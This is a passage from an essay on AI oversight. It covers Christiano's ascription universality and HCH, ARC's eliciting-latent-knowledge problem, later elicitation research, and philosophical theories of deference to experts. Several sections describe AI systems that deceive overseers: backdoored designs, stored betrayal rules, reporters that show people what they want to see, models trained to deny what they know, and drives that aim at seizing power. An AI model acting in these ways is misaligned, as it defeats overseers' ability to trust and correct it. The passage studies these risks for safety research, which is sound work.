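- E₁ stands for the overseer's expectations, and E₂ for the ones we ascribe to the delegate.
- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. It might be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, in which case the expectation of X is the statement's probability.
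- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about what the overseer and the delegate believe, and the upright bar means "given". Christiano requires Φ to be "nice", which roughly means simple to state and possible to confirm from finitely many of their numbers, each known only approximately.

If the overseer dominates the delegate, then whatever we learn about their beliefs, our own estimate of X should equal the estimate we then expect the overseer to have. Suppose we learn that the overseer gives a 10% chance that a computer design is unsafe, while the delegate gives 95%. If the overseer dominates, our estimate should be 10%. If our estimate is instead 60%, we think the delegate knows something the overseer has missed, so the overseer doesn't dominate.

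An overseer epistemically dominates a delegate if the equation holds under every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to the delegate. No single overseer can dominate all delegates, because a more sophisticated delegate is always possible. Christiano therefore matches an overseer, written A[C], to each computation C. A[C] is somewhat more powerful than C, and in the practical version it can also look at C's workings. The family A is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

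The equation depends on who does the assessing. If the engineers know some fact, an overseer they trust in this way must know it too, even if it is a random number that one of them has just thought up. The engineers can conclude only that they themselves expect the system to serve its users well, and a user with different beliefs may disagree. Christiano thought that a better definition would probably remove this dependence by saying what makes a belief justified, but he saw no immediate way to do it.

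### A computer with a backdoor

In the comments under his post, Christiano gave an example of what such an overseer would achieve. A delegate proposes a computer design containing a backdoor that would let an attacker take control. The delegate's earlier designs may all have been sound, so its track record gives no warning. A reviewer could check each circuit and find it sensible, because the danger lies in how the circuits work together.

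If the delegate put the backdoor there, it knows the backdoor exists. An overseer that dominates the delegate therefore knows too, and rejects the design without having to invent the trick itself. A delegate that learns from the overseer's verdicts then gains nothing by proposing such designs.

Christiano accepts that a delegate will sometimes fool its overseer by luck, when it acts on an assumption that looked silly and turned out to be right. But he claims that the delegate has no expected advantage in finding an attack. If it is plotting something and the overseer can't tell, the plotting is no evidence that harm will follow.

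A delegate can also be dangerous without knowing it. For example, a training process could search for the best moment to betray the overseer and store the result in the finished program as a bare rule, "do this when you see that". The program would then contain no plan for the overseer to know about. Christiano responds to worries about such selection by applying the standard to the whole process, including the search that produced the program.

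### HCH, the candidate overseer

Christiano's main candidate for the overseer is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), the tree Zhu asked about, in which a person consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies. The person at the top, Hugh, has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine.

If Hugh is asked whether a computer design is safe, he might divide it into twenty parts and give each to a copy, asking what that part does and how it could affect the others. Each copy can divide its part into twenty again. Five levels down there are 3.2 million copies, each with a piece small enough for one person to handle. The copies at each higher level combine the answers from the level below, so no one in the tree has to understand the whole design.

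Christiano hoped that such a tree could carry out any reasoning if it were large enough. Specifically, he wanted a tree with a budget of kn steps to dominate anything a tree with a budget of n steps could compute, for some fixed number k. Nobody can build HCH, but a trained AI system might approximate it by predicting what the person would say. Another candidate for approximating it was a debate between AI systems in front of a human judge. He also thought that each person in the tree should see only a limited range of inputs, because a sufficiently strange message might make anyone behave badly.

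### Deduction and physical modelling

Christiano tried the idea on three delegates. Each is built by searching through possible programs for one that correctly answers a set of past questions, and the delegate then uses that program on new questions. The three cases differ in how the program works.

In the deduction case, the program draws short chains of conclusions from the facts in front of it and a few axioms. The axioms might be the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow these steps, so it can work out how probable the past answers would be if the axioms were true. If that probability is high, the axioms are likely by Bayes' rule, so HCH learns the axiom about Bob from the same evidence that led the search to it. HCH can then repeat the program's deductions and reach all the same conclusions.

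The modelling case is harder. The program sets up a physical situation, calculates what will happen next, and reads its answer from the result. HCH can again check that the program's laws of motion predict well. But suppose the program simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob in it. We could reasonably say that the program knows what they are talking about, although its memory holds only the positions of atoms.

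To know this too, the overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a proposed translation from the program's terms into the overseer's. One such hypothesis might be that a certain cloud of atoms is Alice and the pressure waves leaving it are her speech. If those waves match the words Alice actually said, the hypothesis explains what would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. A Bayesian overseer can therefore come to believe it and apply it to moments that nobody recorded.

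### Alien reasoning

For the last case, Christiano wanted a method that works but that nobody would recognize as thinking. The program makes a forecast, such as the probability that the stock market will rise today, by filling in a square matrix. Among all the matrices that satisfy certain constraints, it picks the positive semidefinite one with the largest log determinant, then outputs the number in one corner.

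For example, a version of the table could have two uncertain statements, "the market rises today" and "the central bank cuts interest rates today", each with the value 1 if true and 0 if false. Each entry is the expected value of the product of its row's and column's values. Since that product is 1 only when both statements are true and 0 otherwise, the entry is the probability that both are true. On the diagonal, where the row and column have the same statement, the entry is that statement's probability.

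Suppose the chance of a cut is 60%, and a cut is certain to make the market rise. Then the probability of both a cut and a rise is also 60%. In the table below, p is the unknown probability of a rise, and the extra row is for something that is certainly true.

| | Certain truth | Market rises | Bank cuts rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain truth** | 1 | p | 0.6 |
| **Market rises** | p | p | 0.6 |
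| **Bank cuts rates** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Positive semidefinite means that no weighted sum of the statements has a square with a negative expected value. Real probabilities always pass this test, because squares are never negative. For "market rises" minus "bank cuts rates", the expected value of the square is p − 2 × 0.6 + 0.6, which is p − 0.6, so p must be at least 0.6. For "certain truth" minus "market rises", it is 1 − p, so p can't be more than 1.

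The determinant is a single number calculated from the whole table. Here it equals

0.6 × (1 − p) × (p − 0.6),

which is zero at p = 0.6 and at p = 1 and largest halfway between them. Its logarithm peaks at the same place, so the program forecasts a rise with a probability of 80%.

A person could get 80% by familiar reasoning. A cut has a 60% chance of happening and guarantees a rise. In the other 40% of cases, the market has an even chance of rising, which adds another 20%. The program never calculates what happens without a cut, and the two methods may give different answers on larger tables. With thousands of rows, no one could explain in ordinary terms why the corner entry has the value it does.

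### Learning to read the table

An overseer can easily learn that the program's forecasts are good, since every one can be checked against the market. The rest of the table is harder to evaluate. The program outputs only the corner entry, but the other entries also look like beliefs, and one of them might be the probability that a large bank is insolvent. These entries have no track record, and the rows have no labels.

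The bridging hypothesis here is a proposed set of labels. If the overseer swaps the two labels in the small example, the same numbers imply that the market never rises without a rate cut, and anyone who has seen it do so can reject those labels. In a large table, thousands of such relations have to fit what the overseer already knows, which leaves far fewer possible sets of labels.

Even if a set of labels fits, the entries may be inaccurate. Christiano compares two explanations of the program's success. In the first, the constraints and the determinant happen to produce a table that predicts well. In the second, the world tends to be the way that tables with large determinants describe it. The second explains both why the table respects known facts and why its forecasts come true. He hopes this makes the second explanation simpler overall, so that a Bayesian will prefer it in exactly the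 cases where we would accept the reading after reflection.

Christiano doesn't think an overseer can count on having an argument for why the method works, though having one would be safer. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, and a version people could follow might be much longer than the program. Some good methods may have no such argument. So the overseer has to infer the method's reliability from its success, and Christiano admits he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers this case.

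He worried less about a delegate that designs its own successor than about computation that works for no apparent reason. An overseer that knows whatever the original delegate knows also knows why that delegate trusts its successor, and can start its evaluation from those reasons.

### Objections from Zhu and Dai

Zhu accepted that step-by-step verbal reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians had verified most of them that way, but he doubted it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as he knew, no mathematician since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style, so he saw no reason to think a tree of ordinary people would.

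One reply was that the intuitions are less mysterious than their reputation. In a well-known story, Ramanujan heard a puzzle about a street of houses numbered from 1, with one house such that the numbers on its left add up to the same total as the numbers on its right. He said at once that the answer was a continued fraction. If the house is number n and the street has m houses, the condition comes down to n² = m(m + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

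(2m + 1)² − 8n² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, a standard type whose solutions come from a continued fraction, here the one for √8. One solution is house 204 on a street of 288 houses. An experienced number theorist could see most of this within a minute. But one example worked out afterwards is weak evidence about the rest of his work.

Christiano himself replied that the overseer doesn't have to reproduce the intuition. It may rely on an intuition that has worked, and has to do more only when the intuition also implies facts that can't be tested with the data that led the overseer to trust it. The odds calculation for Hardy's letters showed that a run of successes provides little evidence about such facts.

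Dai objected that this kind of oversight could take too much work. He guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer a theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did in order to dominate it. That might require new theory, such as a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Christiano had assumed that k times the delegate's computation would be enough. But if the overseer's computation grows as the square of the delegate's, a delegate that runs for a trillion steps needs an overseer that runs for a trillion trillion. Dai added that an overseer who understands everything in a model while training it is effectively programming it by hand, through small adjustments. He doubted that such a method could keep up with developers who accept programs they don't understand.

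Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know the facts that the model knows, but doesn't need to understand everything the model does. His example was linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data. A fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet fitting one is far easier than designing it by hand. This shows that overseeing a simple model can take little effort. It sets no limit on the effort needed to oversee a model like Zhu's theorem-prover, and Dai's question about that effort remains open.

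### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, published a different approach to the same difficulty. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows, so that the overseer would not have to work that out.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's many devices, and its plans are too complicated for people to follow. A part of the system called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People choose a plan whose predicted footage looks good. But a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera also produces good footage. The predictor must represent the picture somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly.

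The proposed remedy is a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. They hope to get a direct translator, which converts what the predictor knows into human terms. They may instead get a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe.

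| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: diamond there? | Human simulator: diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only cases like those in the top two rows can go into the training data, because people would label cases like the bottom one wrongly. The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases, so training does not favor the translator. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies them.

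ARC proposed remedies and then looked for a conceivable case in which each would fail. One remedy was to have a trusted person tamper with the camera in ways that would fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter could still match those labels by simulating a person who checks for every trick that people could think of. Another was to have AI assistants teach people enough science to understand the predictor. But training may find knowledge with less compute than any process that also explains it. Christiano and colleagues compare a powerful model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain the folding, which might take far more compute to train.

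People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no concept of diamonds. The overseer then again needs a bridging hypothesis, to translate between the model's concepts and its own. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification. They argue that it remains even if debate and HCH-like methods work perfectly, which is why Christiano turned to it.

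Developers can also favour some reporters over others for reasons other than their answers, such as simplicity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but its size depends only on people, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, the simulator could therefore be simpler. The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. One, described in its *ELK prize results*, was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can meet this test by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that a person would find believable.

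These cases show that nobody has an argument that training won't produce a human simulator, but they don't show that it will. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Progress by 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. Their example is an AI weather reporter that sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and must also answer questions about sunshine, which nobody measures. The developers' feedback can depend only on what they observe, not directly on whether the sun shone. An agent that says what the developers would conclude therefore earns as much reward as an honest one, however conditions change. The theorem states that no training strategy based only on feedback about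 behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong.

The paper's title overstates its theorem. A strategy that isn't certain to succeed may still succeed most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover strategies that look inside the model.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but would not admit to knowing the user's gender. Of the techniques an auditor used to discover the secrets, the best in every setting were versions of writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. This result is encouraging for secrets that fit in a sentence. However, a user's gender needs no bridging hypothesis, so the experiment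 doesn't test whether elicitation works when the model's cognition is unlike the overseer's.

The results are less encouraging for questions that people can't judge for themselves. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no human labels. They also tested methods that train on easy questions in the hope of getting honest answers to hard ones, as ARC's developers do with the vault. They built datasets around three difficulties they expect in real use. No method did reliably well on all three, not even the new combinations they had hoped would be more robust.

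*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how good its evaluator is, with evaluators ranging from poor to good. After training, developers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will learn how its answers should change as the evaluator improves, and will continue that pattern. ARC's counterexample still seems to apply, since a model could learn to simulate better and better human judges without reporting what no human judge could find out.

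ARC has moved to a different kind of question. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes a research agenda organized around the "matching sampling principle". Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, explains it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking for himself rather than for ARC. The aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by examining the model's contents rather than a sample of its behaviour. Winer's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. An overseer who trusts a track record makes that assumption.

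He illustrates the rule by estimating an average. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd. Sampling gives an estimated average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04. Winer's kind of estimator starts from zero, because there is no reason to expect one sign over the other, and changes its estimate only for the numbers that have been checked. It gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the true average were far from zero, there would be a structural reason for it, and ARC's idea is to find that reason and give it to the estimator as advice.

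Winer also gives a reason to take Dai's worry about the resources required seriously. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. An overseer who received a finished model scrambled this way could not reverse engineer it with any practical amount of resources. ARC therefore plans to watch the model during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

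So far ARC has a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. The result is an average over networks with random weights, but trained networks have structure that ARC would have to find. Work on telling whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons, which would bear directly on the vault, is mostly on hold. Winer writes that nobody has yet turned this goal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and feeding it to the estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

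## Deferring to a delegate whose reasoning one cannot follow

Neither Christiano's proposal nor ARC's later research has yet given anyone an overseer that knows whatever a large AI model knows. Until one exists, people who use such models often have to decide whether to trust conclusions that they can't trace. A simple argument implies that they should not trust a delegate who thinks differently from them:

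1. An overseer should trust a delegate only if it has grounds for thinking the delegate reliable.
2. Those grounds have to come from following the delegate's reasoning.
3. To follow the reasoning, the overseer must share the delegate's reasoning style.

Some philosophers reject the demand for grounds. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman points out that what the hearer then learns about the speaker can easily cancel this reason. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed and someone nearby is describing the passing cars, you may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. A default in favour of belief also doesn't help when two experts contradict each other. An overseer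 who meets an unfamiliar delegate usually has some reason for doubt already, so it needs grounds for trust even if Burge and Foley are right about testimony in general.

Following an argument is easier than finding it, so the claim that following requires a shared style of thinking is too strong. A number theorist can see why Ramanujan's puzzle about the houses leads to a continued fraction without having his instinct for continued fractions. The claim is more plausible for something like Christiano's forecasting program, whose steps nobody would recognize as reasoning. Whether to defer to a delegate like that depends on whether there are grounds for trusting it other than its reasoning.

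### Davidson on interpretation

An argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson seems to make likeness necessary for understanding someone, before the question of trust arises. He asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. What people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe, so an interpreter can't work out either without assuming something about the other. Davidson's answer, known as the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about things in plain view and to look for meanings that make this so. In a passage that Lander University (2005) quotes, he writes that an interpreter has to treat other people as broadly similar to himself in how consistent their beliefs are and how often they are right.

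One of his examples concerns two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the second mast stands. A ketch sails by, and a friend with good eyesight calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, but more probably he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can weigh these two explanations only because you and he agree about nearly everything else, including that you are looking at a boat with masts.

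Davidson went on to reject the idea that people or cultures might conceptualize the world in radically different ways. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he took different conceptual schemes to be languages that nobody could translate into each other. He argued that if we could translate nothing a creature uttered, we would have no reason to think it was speaking a language. This argument weakens the idea of an alien AI less than it seems to. If Del Rivo is right that an advanced AI's everyday concepts would stay close to ours, an interpreter would have plenty of agreement to start from.

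The argument is about agreement over facts, which people can reach through very different reasoning. A physics-based weather model and an AI model, for example, mostly put the storms in the same places. The overseer applies charity to Christiano's table of market forecasts by looking for row labels that make most of the entries true. This can succeed even if the overseer doesn't understand the method that filled in the table. We also rely on some things, such as thermometers, without ascribing any beliefs to them. But we do need to understand the conclusion. Papin could act on a forecast of a Category 5 hurricane because he knew what that meant.

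To trust a delegate, an overseer has to predict that it will be right, or at least that its mistakes will be tolerable, but doesn't have to predict its answer. If Papin could have worked out in advance what the DeepMind model would forecast, he would not have needed it.

### Total trust

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, developed a theory of deference that says nothing about how an expert reasons. They propose that you defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with the expert's opinions than with your own. They then prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

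E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Here X is a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and t is a number. E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, and E_π is your own expectation. The condition is that, for every X and t, if you learn that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should become at least t too.

This example adapts one of their simple cases to rain. You think there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and you know that the forecaster will give rain 90% if it is going to rain and 20% if it is not. Someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. At 60 cents, you would refuse it. The forecaster would buy it only if it was going to rain, which happens half the time and makes a profit of 40 cents, so letting the forecaster choose is worth 20 cents to you. At 10 cents you would both buy, and at 95 cents you would both refuse. You would not do better by choosing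 for yourself at any ticket price.

You trust this forecaster without adopting her probabilities, since hearing "90%" would make you certain of rain. Another forecaster might give rain a 20% chance when it is going to rain and an 80% chance when it is not. If you let her choose your side of an even bet on rain, you lose every time.

An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose an adviser values houses to the nearest £20,000. When he values one at £300,000 or more, you expect it to be worth only £280,000 on average, so you don't totally trust him. Someone offers you a choice between a house and £290,000 in cash. The adviser would take the house whenever he valued it at £300,000 or more, and you would expect to be £10,000 worse off than with the cash. Otherwise he would take the cash. So you would do better to take the cash yourself without asking him. You can construct a choice like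 this from any failure of total trust.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable way of scoring them. Neither equivalence requires the expert to reason as you do. But both theorems are about your expectations, which might be wrong. Someone convinced that a fortune-teller is accurate can satisfy the condition. The theorems specify what an overseer needs grounds to believe, but they don't provide those grounds.

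Few delegates deserve this trust on every question. Dorst and colleagues would defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Their theorem about accuracy also holds for a single quantity, and they conjecture that their theorem about decisions holds for a single question.

If you trust an expert on only one question, you may still be able to improve on her judgment. In a case with the same structure as one of theirs, a forecaster is certain of rain on a quarter of days and certain of dry weather on another quarter, and is always right. On the other half she says 60%, but it rains on only half of those days. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 55 cents. If you knew only that it rains half the time, you would never buy it. Letting her decide earns you an average of 8.75 cents a day, but buying only when she is certain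 of rain earns you 11.25 cents. You can correct her without knowing how she makes her forecasts, as long as you know how often it rains when she says 60%.

### What a novice can find out

The claim that grounds must come from following the reasoning resembles John Hardwig's view that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Hardwig thought the layperson could still gain knowledge through such reliance. Goldman took "blind" to imply that the layperson could not be rationally justified, and looked for evidence that would help someone choose between rival experts. The novices he considered have no opinions in the field that they trust enough to use.

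Goldman compares laypeople judging between experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

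Only the arguments require the novice to understand any of the experts' reasoning. Even there, Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. The agreement of others is useful only if they judge somewhat independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right. A second AI model trained on much the same data as the first may not add much either.

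Relying on a delegate's credentials means trusting the judgment of whoever awarded them. A medical board can certify a surgeon because its members understand surgery or because they know how the surgeon's patients fared. If the board could not follow the delegate's reasoning, it could judge only by results. A delegate's interests are easier for an outsider to investigate. Someone who knows no statistics can still discover that a drug company paid for a study. For an AI model, the overseer can ask what its training rewarded.

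Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't assess an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. But judging a record takes skill. Someone impressed by a fund manager's five good years may not realize how many managers would do as well by luck. An overseer can have this skill without knowing anything about how the delegate thinks.

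So an overseer can have grounds for trust without following the reasoning. But Goldman's evidence shows at most that the delegate tends to be right. If the delegate also acts on its conclusions, the overseer must also consider what the delegate wants.

### Delegating to a system with different values

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when people should hand decisions over to AI systems. In their model, the answer depends on the delegate's accuracy, its alignment (how closely its aims match the overseer's) and its reach (the range of decisions and options available to it), and the overseer is uncertain about all three. The model treats both parties as ideal reasoners who maximize expected value, though Herrmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems rarely fit this description.

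Delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. The delegate must share every preference between actions that the overseer would have if she knew exactly what the delegate believes and values. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove this in an extended version under the same title. If the two disagree about even one pair of actions, one can construct a decision in which only that disagreement matters, and the overseer would lose by delegating it. The proof assumes that the delegate might face such constructed decisions.

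In practice a delegate faces a limited mix of decisions, and delegating only has to leave the overseer better off on average across that mix. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims. Alice can open any of three boxes, and Bob can open those three and two more that always pay out. Choosing sensibly, Alice makes an average of 0.67 per box and Bob makes 1.9. If Bob charges a fee of 1 per box, their interests conflict, but Alice still gets 0.9 by delegating to him, which is more than she makes alone. Even a delegate who wanted to harm her would be worth using if his worst option were better for her than her own best option. However, a delegate with more options can also leave the overseer worse off if the extra options include worse ones.

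Those figures are plain average payoffs. To compare delegates with different reach, Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalizes missed gains, and following it can lead to bad decisions. In another of their examples, someone who followed the score would pay an adviser $50 for choices worth only about $23 on average. Their conclusion that delegation doesn't require full alignment follows from the average payoffs in the example of the boxes, so it doesn't depend on that score.

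### When the record stops applying

Suppose that acting on a claim gains 1 if the claim is true and loses 2 if it is false, while not acting gains nothing. A delegate gives the claim 90%, and on the kinds of cases the overseer has tested, its claims at 90% do turn out true 90% of the time. Acting is then worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

But the new case may not be of a kind the overseer has tested. Let q be the probability of that, and suppose that the delegate is right only half the time on such cases. Acting on them is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Overall, deference is worth

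0.7 × (1 − q) − 0.5 × q = 0.7 − 1.2q,

which is positive only while q is below about 0.58.

This leaves a lot of room for doubt, but only because a mistake costs so little. The room shrinks quickly as the loss grows.

| Loss if the claim is false | Value on tested kinds | Value on other kinds | Deference pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 0.17 |
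| 8 | 0.1 | −3.5 | 0.03 |

If the loss from a mistake is 9 or more, a delegate that is right 90% of the time isn't worth following even on the kinds of cases it was tested on. The limit on q is lower if the delegate is deceptive. With a loss of 2, it falls from 0.58 to 0.26 if the delegate's claims are always false outside the tested kinds.

An overseer who can recognize unfamiliar cases can decline to act on them. With q at 0.3 and a loss of 2, deferring every time is worth 0.34, while deferring only on familiar cases is worth 0.49. Knowing where a delegate's competence ends is therefore valuable, even if the overseer can't improve the delegate.

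The overseer can't determine q from the track record, because the record contains only tested cases. How the overseer chose the tests partly determines q. If they were a random sample of the cases the delegate will actually face, q stays low until the world changes. Reach raises q, because a delegate that can do things nobody else can will meet situations nobody has tested. For example, Bob's two extra boxes are valuable to Alice, but she has never seen anyone open them.

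*Evaluating expertise* contrasts judging experts only by their past accuracy with examining what makes them accurate, which gives a better idea of how far their expertise extends. Musgrave's explanation of why AI models struggle with hurricane intensity is an example of the second approach.

### Is likeness evidence about q?

A shared reasoning style can help an overseer estimate q. In a footnote, Goldman notes that Foley's case for trusting other people rests partly on their similarity to oneself. If I am entitled to trust my own faculties, and yours are much like mine, I have some reason to trust yours. I can also use my own sense of which problems are alike to guess where you will go wrong. For example, if a doctor can set a broken left arm, I can assume she can set a right one without testing her on it.

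With an alien delegate this kind of guess is much less safe. Image classifiers have a well-known weakness to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives a different label. The overseer would say that the altered picture was of the tested kind, and would be wrong. "The same kind of case" is a judgement that the overseer makes with its own concepts, and the delegate may divide up the cases differently. (Likeness has a drawback too, since an overseer may fail to notice mistakes that it would have made itself.)

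In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how human-like an AI's motives need to be. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. They expect the same drives to lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or new situations.

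Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the drives are strange, but he argues that they would have to be exactly right only if we wanted an AI that could safely run the world without correction. He wants AI systems that follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power. They could do this for reasons no human would have, as long as they do it on every dangerous input they actually encounter. He uses image classifiers to support the opposite point from the one above, since they process pictures in a somewhat inhuman way yet are reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike those in their training data.

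He also gives reasons to think AI systems may be less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Developers first train them on vast amounts of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty early, and their motives may end up built from these concepts, though he grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. When he wrote, most of the bad behaviour researchers had seen in AI models served goals that people could readily understand. He also complains that people who count strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard often don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

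Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that the generalization that matters most is importantly different in kind. The calculation about Hardy's letters supports that reply. Good behaviour in new situations is almost no evidence against drives that misfire only when the AI has a real chance of taking power, unless some of those situations gave it that chance.

The comparison with classifiers has another weakness, which is that the stakes differ. Mislabelling a cat does little harm and someone can correct it, but if a mistake means losing control of a powerful AI, even a tiny q is too much. Herrmann and colleagues similarly say that learning by trial whether to delegate becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new case, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in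 AI systems smarter than we are.

### What remains of the argument

The original argument doesn't hold as a general rule, because a record of tested cases can justify trust in reasoning that nobody can follow. An overseer needs grounds for trust and enough shared vocabulary and beliefs to understand the delegate's conclusions, but it doesn't need to share the delegate's reasoning style or even all of its values.

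A weaker version of the argument still holds. To rely on the delegate's track record, the overseer has to judge that the new case is like the old ones, and it is worse at judging this when the delegate's reasoning is unlike its own. It can partly make up for this by testing on more varied cases and by keeping the delegate away from decisions where a mistake would be very harmful. For some questions, though, the delegate can supply a certificate along with its answer, which lets the overseer check each conclusion separately, even when the case is unlike any it has tested.

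## Machine-checked proofs, from the four-colour theorem to AI mathematics

A written proof is a kind of certificate, since it lets a reader confirm a theorem without knowing how anyone found it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, but no reader could confirm the proof unaided. The theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours.

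Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries. They also showed that a map containing any of these can't be the smallest, because one could shrink the arrangement and get a smaller map that still needs five colours. So no map needs five colours. They did the first step by hand, over hundreds of pages. For the second, a program checked an enormous number of colourings, which took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

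### Tymoczko's objection and the replies

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this proof changes what mathematical knowledge is. He thought a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through it and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so anyone who believed the theorem was relying on evidence that the machine and its program had worked properly. Physicists routinely rely on such evidence, but mathematical knowledge was supposed to need only reasoning.

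Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, who starts by publishing ordinary proofs. Later he writes that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of these results, but they admire him so much that they accept them all because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought accepting a result on the basis of a computer's output has the same form. We have better grounds for trusting the computer than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but the grounds are empirical in both cases.

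Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. On his view, computers let mathematicians check longer proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that year that ordinary proofs already depend on empirical evidence. Someone who adds a long column of figures on paper trusts their own memory and attention, so, they argued, the four-colour theorem differs from older mathematics only in degree.

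The theorem's history supports these replies. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that anyone could survey, but Percy Heawood did not find the mistake in it until eleven years later. One of the errors found in Appel and Haken's proof was in the part done by hand. When Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler computer proof in the 1990s, they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully verified the part Appel and Haken did by hand.

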